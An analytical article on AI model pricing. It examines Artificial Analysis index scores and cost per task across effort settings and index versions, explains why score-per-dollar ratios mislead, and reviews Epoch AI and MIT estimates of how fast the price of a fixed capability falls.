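| Effort setting | Score | Output tokens for the whole index | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

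Going from low to medium adds 9 points for 77% more output. Going from high to max adds 2 points and more than doubles both the output and the time. Over the full range, cost per task rises from $1.42 to $6.24.

Three companies released new leading models in November. The next table gives scores under v5 as of that month, with each model at its highest setting. The costs for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol date from October. The cost for GPT-6.2 Sol is estimated from the firm's statement that it was about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's.

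| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $26.54 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | $6.44 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | $7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | about $0.94 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $1.27 |

On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z AI shared the Pareto line. By 17 November, OpenAI held most of it and only Anthropic and Meta had other places, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The #2 model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 5 points above GPT-6 Astra, or about 62. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Neon beats Carbon on score, cost and time. Neon may still be off the line, because GPT-6.2 Astra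 has a higher score and, if it uses tokens much as its predecessor did, its lower prices would bring it to $5 per task or less.

Temporary discounts make models harder to compare on the chart. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) led with a cost of $1.99 per task, 60% of GPT-6 Astra's. That figure included a 50% launch discount. At the standard price, Argon cost $3.98, about 1.2 times as much as Astra. For Carbon a month later, the firm used standard prices throughout, as it explained in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). A customer who got the same 50% discount on Carbon would have paid about $3.88 per task, well below Neon's cost at its highest setting.

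### Points per dollar

Dividing score by cost doesn't work as a formula for reducing the chart to one number. Willison's suggestion that a cheap DeepSeek release might be the "best value-per-intelligence model" available is fine as a casual description of a model that is cheap for its score. Two models from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) illustrate the problem with the formula. In July 2026, under v4.1, Kimi K3 scored 57 at $0.94 per task and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 at $1.04.

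Kimi K3: 57 ÷ 0.94 = 60.6 points per dollar

GPT-5.6 Sol: 59 ÷ 1.04 = 56.7 points per dollar

Kimi K3 comes out ahead. Subtracting 40 from both scores moves the zero of the scale but leaves the 2-point gap between them unchanged.

Kimi K3: 17 ÷ 0.94 = 18.1 points per dollar

GPT-5.6 Sol: 19 ÷ 1.04 = 18.3 points per dollar

Sol ranks higher. The order reverses if zero is set anywhere above 38.2 on the original scale, so the ratio can rank the two models only if the scale has a meaningful zero.

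Ratios of Intelligence Index scores don't mean much. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares the problem to temperature. Two degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one degree, because the Celsius zero is a convention, but ratios do make sense on the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero. Similarly, a score of zero on a test seldom means a complete lack of ability, so doubling the score doesn't mean doubling the ability. The convention is especially visible in the Index's use of AA-Briefcase, where Artificial Analysis sets the zero at an Elo rating of 500. A different choice would shift most models' totals.

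Lewis's second objection is that the scale's units have no better basis than its zero point. A one-point increase could be a large gain in ability at one place on the scale and a small gain at another. A higher score is still evidence of a better model, so the scores can roughly rank models, but they can't show how much better one model is than another.

The ratio also strongly favours cheap models, so it doesn't help someone whose work needs the better model. In June, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 at $0.04 per task, or 1,100 points per dollar, while GPT-5.5 scored 55 at $0.99, or 56 points per dollar.

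The ratio does have a reasonable defence. If the score were a success rate, points per dollar would amount to successes per dollar. The cloud-services company DoiT recommends a measure of this kind for estimating bills:

expected cost per solved task = cost per attempt ÷ probability of success

This works when a customer can detect failures cheaply and retry until an attempt succeeds. But a model that fails a hard problem once will often fail it again. Also, parts of the Intelligence Index, such as the Elo rating, are not success rates. DoiT itself adds the cost of cleaning up wrong outputs that pass automatic checks, and that cost can easily exceed the token price.

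A safer method is to decide what score the work requires and choose the cheapest model that reaches it. Of the two models above, a buyer who needed 57 points would choose Kimi K3, and one who needed 58 would choose Sol. This method uses only the order of the scores, so Lewis's objections hardly apply. But it is hard to know what score is enough, and a model that misses the cut-off by one point may be just as good in practice.

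Another option is to calculate the extra dollars per extra point, which doesn't depend on where the scale's zero is. Sol's 2 additional points cost $0.10, or $0.05 each. In November the step from GPT-6.2 Sol to Gemini 4 Neon cost about $1.40 per point, and the step from Neon to Claude Fable 5.2 about $5. This method still relies on points being equally valuable across the scale, but it makes the price of an upgrade clear. If a point were worth one percentage point of success, Fable 5.2 would succeed on 8 more tasks in 100 than GPT-6.2 Sol and cost $2,560 more for those 100 tasks, so the upgrade would pay for itself only if each failure cost more than $320.

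### How the index version changes the cost

A new version of the index changes costs as well as scores. The table shows cost per task at max effort in three versions, with the score in brackets where the firm gave one.

| Model | v4.1.1, early September 2026 | v4.3, September 2026 | v5, late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $1.67 (61) | $3.26 (53) | $6.24 (57) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $3.76 (66) | $7.63 (53) | $13.04 |
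| GPT-6.1 Sol | not yet released | $0.72 (52) | $1.27 (55) |

GPT-6 Astra's cost per task almost quadrupled in under two months, although its list price in November was the same as in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* on 3 September. The model would have fallen from 36.5 to 9.1 points per dollar.

The tasks had become longer. AA-Briefcase, with its multi-week business projects, joined the index in September, and v5 added two more tests of long technical tasks and dropped shorter ones. The higher figures therefore reflect longer tasks and don't mean that AI had become more expensive.

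Cost ratios between models are more stable than the dollar amounts. Fable 5.1 cost 2.3 times as much as Astra under v4.1.1 and v4.3, and 2.1 times as much under v5. Astra cost 4.5 times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol in September, based on the figures in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), and 4.9 times as much in October.

Costs also change within a version. The $13.04 for Fable 5.1 comes from the launch of v5, while the model's page lists $10.85, perhaps after a new run. For the older Claude Fable 5, the firm published $3.25 in June, $2.75 in July and $3.14 in September, all under v4.1 or v4.1.1. A difference as small as the one between Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore be unreliable.

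### Predicting a user's own bill

The average cost per index task is a poor guide to what a particular job will cost, because costs vary widely with the kind of work. In the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5 cost about $3 per index task but $22.30 per AA-Briefcase task. Users can get a closer estimate from the cost on the single test that most resembles their own work.

Large cost differences between models seem to hold across kinds of work. On the June index, Fable 5 cost about 80 times as much per task as DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the firm's index for strategy and operations work, it cost more than 100 times as much, $3.48 against $0.03, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. Smaller differences are less consistent. Astra cost 60% more than GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index but only 15% more on coding.

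Caching can affect cost more than the choice of model does. On the index, GPT-6 Astra used about 31 input tokens for every output token, and Claude Fable 5.2 used about 103. Artificial Analysis (2026) calculated that when Anthropic cut its price for cache hits with Fable 5.1, that change alone saved about $1.40 per task. The tokens the firm used to run Fable 5.2 on the whole index would cost about $15,500 if all the input came from the cache and $237,000 if none did. A real bill would fall between the two, but a customer whose software uses the cache poorly could pay several times the published cost per task.

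The effort setting is easier to check. The firm's headline scores and costs are usually for a model's highest effort setting, but GPT-6 Astra runs at medium effort unless the customer changes it. At medium effort it scores 52 instead of 57, writes a third as much and finishes in about a third of the time.

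## How fast the price of a fixed capability falls

A buyer who chooses the cheapest model that reaches a required score can often find a cheaper one a few months later. To measure this decline, analysts pick a score and record the lowest price on offer at each date:

price at fixed capability = lowest price, at a given date, of any model that reaches the chosen score

The price may be per token, per task or for running a whole test. Analysts compare declines over different periods by converting them to an annual factor:

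annual factor = (starting price ÷ final price)^(1 ÷ number of years)

For example, GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. In March 2023 it cost $37.50 per million tokens, according to data from Epoch AI, which uses the old 3:1 blend. By December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 could beat that score for $0.12 per million tokens. The price fell by a factor of about 312 in 1.75 years, or a factor of about 27 per year (312^(1 ÷ 1.75)).

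That calculation uses only the first and last prices. Epoch AI instead fitted a straight line to the logarithms of all six successive lowest prices, which gave a 40-fold fall per year. The fitted line starts at $53 and ends at $0.08, so it falls further than the actual prices did.

### Artificial Analysis' charts and statements

On its *AI Trends* page, Artificial Analysis plots the lowest cost per task over time at several thresholds on its Progress Index, which it designed for comparisons across years. Similar charts show the price of output tokens, minutes per task and output speed. The costs are measured on Intelligence Index tasks, so the dollar amounts still depend on which version of the Intelligence Index is used.

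The captions give no annual rate. In Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a recording of a June 2026 talk, co-founder Cameron says that the cost of a given level of intelligence often falls 10 to 100 times within six to eighteen months. By this account large savings are common, but the range is too broad to use as a rate. A tenfold fall in eighteen months is 4.6 times a year, while a hundredfold fall in six months is 10,000 times a year. Cameron's chart also grouped models into bands ten points wide, so a model that scores 41 can replace one that scored 49, which may exaggerate the fall.

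The founders told Latent Space in January 2026 that GPT-4's level of ability had become 100 to 1,000 times cheaper since that model's launch almost three years earlier, or roughly 5 to 12 times cheaper each year. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* report on 2025 found that the token price of matching the newer o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, fell much faster, dropping 128-fold from the start of the year. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that each new level of intelligence had become cheaper more quickly than the one before.

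### The cost of running a test

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measures the cost of running whole tests, which accounts for how much each model writes. The MIT researchers recovered Artificial Analysis' prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from the Internet Archive and took the lowest input and output price for each model. They took scores and token counts from Epoch AI's database for three tests: GPQA Diamond; OTIS Mock AIME, a set of mock mathematics competition papers; and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix faults in real software. They treated each price change as a new data point. GPQA Diamond has 138 points from 93 models, but SWE-bench Verified has only 21 from 19.

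For each test, they fitted this equation:

log(cost of test) = a + b × logit(score) + c × years

The logit of a score is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts almost four times as much as one from 50% to 55%. The coefficient c is the yearly change in log cost between models with the same score, so cost falls by a factor of e^(−c) each year. On GPQA Diamond, c is about −1.67, which means costs fell by a factor of 5.3 a year.

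The main results cover only models on the Pareto line, so they exclude any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. The table gives annual factors with 90% confidence intervals.

| Test | Pareto line | All models | Pareto line, open weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 3.8 (2.1–6.8) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 7.0 (3.7–13.2) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) |
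| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | 1.6 (0.4–6.9) | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the Pareto results as prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They describe the fall across all models as smaller by almost a factor of two, and suggest that many developers were aiming for other things, such as speed. The interval for SWE-bench Verified is wide enough to include no fall in costs.

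Prices fell at very different rates for weak and strong models, which a single rate for each test does not show. When the researchers grouped models into bands by GPQA Diamond score and tracked the cheapest in each, the cost fell by a factor of 31 per year in the highest band and 1.7 in the lowest. They suspect that makers of stronger models gained more from techniques such as distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

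The researchers also estimated how much of the decline came from better algorithms. For this they used open-weights models, because competition between hosts should keep prices close to the cost of running them. Hardware of a given performance gets 30% cheaper each year, so they divided the annual factors by 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43:

GPQA Diamond: 4.6 ÷ 1.43 = 3.2

OTIS Mock AIME: 4.7 ÷ 1.43 = 3.3

They attribute the remaining factor of about 3 to algorithms, a category that includes better training data and more efficient model designs. Because this factor is what remains after the other adjustments, it also includes any errors in them. The estimate depends heavily on using the Pareto line. Across all open-weights models, the same calculation gives 1.9 on the mathematics papers and 0.85 on GPQA Diamond. A result below 1 means that costs fell more slowly than hardware prices.

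### Why Epoch AI's estimates are higher

In 2025 Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI applied their line-fitting method to 21 combinations of test and score. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell most slowly, from $2.00 to $0.07 per million tokens in 19 months. The price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond fell fastest, from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months. The 900 figure extrapolates this 62-fold fall to a full year. It is based on four models, and the last, Phi 4, accounts for a factor of 18.

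Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower estimates. One is that token prices don't account for the extra tokens that newer models generate, especially reasoning models. Epoch AI excluded reasoning models because of this problem, and it also checked the cost of running the tests for six of its trends. Those costs fell at similar rates to token prices, and the largest difference was between a 200-fold and a 400-fold fall per year. Token use therefore explains at most a factor of two for the models Epoch AI studied.

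The MIT researchers also suggest that prices may have fallen unusually fast before their data begin in April 2024. Epoch AI's results suggest the opposite, since its median rate of price decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year when it excluded data from before January 2024.

Their remaining reason, that they had almost ten times as many models per test, is more convincing, since one cheap release can dominate a series of four models. The choice of score levels probably matters too. Epoch AI chose the scores of record-setting models, so each series begins with the price of a new leading model. The main MIT regression fits one rate to weak and strong models together, but in the study's highest score band the price fell 31-fold a year, which is much closer to Epoch AI's median.

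### A 56-fold fall in under six months

In August 2026 Benjamin Dichter used Artificial Analysis' scores and costs per task in a CatalystNeuro blog post, *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*. Under v4.1.1 of the index, a level of intelligence that cost $1.22 per task in February cost $0.022 in August, which Dichter calls a 56-fold fall in under six months. At that pace, the cost would fall more than 3,100-fold (56 × 56) in a year. Yet in the same post he expects a 100-fold fall to take about a year, and puts the cost of a given level at about a thirtieth of what it was a year earlier.

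The figures probably differ so much because they cover different capability levels and periods. A comparison with August 2025 can include only levels that some model had already reached by then. The best models of spring 2026 were well above those levels, and Dichter notes that their capability was not available at any price a year earlier. The 56-fold fall is for one level, and its starting price of $1.22 may have been close to the price of the first model to reach it. At a rate of 100 times a year, prices fall tenfold in six months, so the price of this level fell by over five times the factor that the general rate implies.

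The dates matter because annualising a half-year change assumes that the next six months will repeat it. Epoch AI's prices for matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond show how wrong that assumption can be. Between November 2023 and May 2024, the price fell from $15.00 to $0.13, a rate of about 11,000-fold a year. Over the next seven months it fell only to $0.12, a rate of 1.1-fold a year. A line fitted across many capability levels and model launches averages these fast and slow declines, which is presumably why Dichter's general rate is so much lower.

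The 30-fold and 100-fold figures are therefore more believable as annual rates. The larger fall still made a practical difference to Dichter, who wanted a model to read about 10,000 scientific papers and check whether each had reused certain datasets. With a model as capable as the best one available that spring, this would have cost several thousand dollars in March, but by August it cost little more than a hundred.

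### Objections to the falling-price figures

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that if such trends hold, any capability that exists today will soon be very cheap. There are several reasons to be careful with this conclusion.

The first model to reach a level has little competition, so its maker can charge a high price. Some of the later fall in price comes from shrinking profit margins rather than better technology. Gundlach and colleagues measure this by comparing the overall decline with the decline among open-weights models. The overall annual factor is 2.5 times the open-weights factor on the mathematics papers, but only 1.2 times on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI found no clear evidence that shrinking margins had caused the price drops. Buyers save money whatever the cause, but shrinking margins can lower prices only so far.

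List prices also differ from the cost of running a model. A company may sell at a loss to win customers, and prices could then rise again. Open-weights models are a useful check because many competing hosts are unlikely to lose money on the same model for long, and prices for these models also fell quickly. The MIT researchers excluded models with a price of zero, which they took to be promotions. They also excluded price increases, most of which occurred when cheap providers stopped offering an old model.

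Another problem is that developers may tune cheap models to public tests. Epoch AI warns that this seems to have become more common since 2024, when the fastest price declines in its data began. Phi 4 is the final, cheapest model in nine of Epoch AI's 21 series, all of them on science, mathematics or coding tests. It matched GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, but ranked below the older GPT-4 Turbo on Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. This could reflect tuning, or the small model may be better at exam questions than at conversation. By Epoch AI's fitted prices, the price of GPT-4o's level of performance fell by a factor of about 900 a year when measured on GPQA Diamond, and by a factor of about 180 when measured on Chatbot Arena, which is much slower but still very fast.

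Prices also fall in jumps when companies release new models. In July 2026, after a run of launches, Artificial Analysis reported that the lowest cost of a model scoring 51 under v4.1 had fallen from $0.32 to $0.21 per task within days. Annualising that change over eight days would imply that prices fall by a factor of more than 200 million a year. The size of the jump depended on the score required. A buyer who needed 59 points could replace Claude Fable 5, at $2.75 per task, with GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04, but one who needed 60 points still had to pay for Fable 5. Using several score levels and at least a year of data makes the result much less sensitive to any one launch.

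### The rising cost of the best models

Although the price of a fixed capability has fallen, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a test rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. This estimate is rough because their data contain only seven record-setting models for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other tests.

The price of a fixed capability can fall while the cost of the best model rises, because the score stays the same in the first case and keeps increasing in the second. In an example from the MIT researchers, inference (running a model) becomes 10 times cheaper, but a slightly better result needs 100 times as much of it. The best result then costs 10 times more than before, even though the old result is 10 times cheaper.

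Some of the progress on tests has come from this extra spending. Among Pareto-line models on GPQA Diamond, the logit of the score rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 in a regression that held cost constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference on the other two tests.

The founders of Artificial Analysis have explained the two trends with six rough multipliers, which also appear in the firm's report on 2025. Three reduce costs. Smaller models, including sparse ones that use only some of their parameters for each token, need a tenth of the computing power, and better software and better hardware each cut costs to a third. Together these make a fixed level of capability about 90 times cheaper, close to the 100-fold fall that Artificial Analysis reports for GPT-4's level. The other three raise costs, because larger models need 5 times the computing power per query, reasoning models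 write 10 times as many tokens, and agents make 20 times as many requests.

5 × 10 × 20 ÷ 90 = 11

This agrees with the firm's statement that a single "deep research" query, in which a model investigates at length, can cost over 10 times as much as a query to the original GPT-4. But the firm calls the multipliers "highly indicative", so they illustrate the explanation but add little evidence for it.

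A fixed level of reasoning can also become cheaper when models need fewer tokens to reach it, a saving that a chart of token prices would not show. Epoch AI reports that in April 2025 o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million.

Prices fall much more slowly when capability is not held fixed. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, or fall by factors of 1.9 and 1.6 per year. A customer who always buys the latest model in the same tier therefore gets a modest price cut, plus any improvements in the new model.

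Both trends appeared within a few weeks in late 2026, under v5 of the Intelligence Index. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task. The new top-scoring model, Claude Fable 5.2, cost 2.6 times as much per task as Claude Opus 5.5, which had the top score when v5 came out.

Falling prices create a problem for people who test models for dangerous abilities. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) argues that thoroughly testing the newest capabilities costs millions of dollars a year, but that many people will soon have cheap access to them. Waiting for the tests to become affordable would leave little time to prepare.
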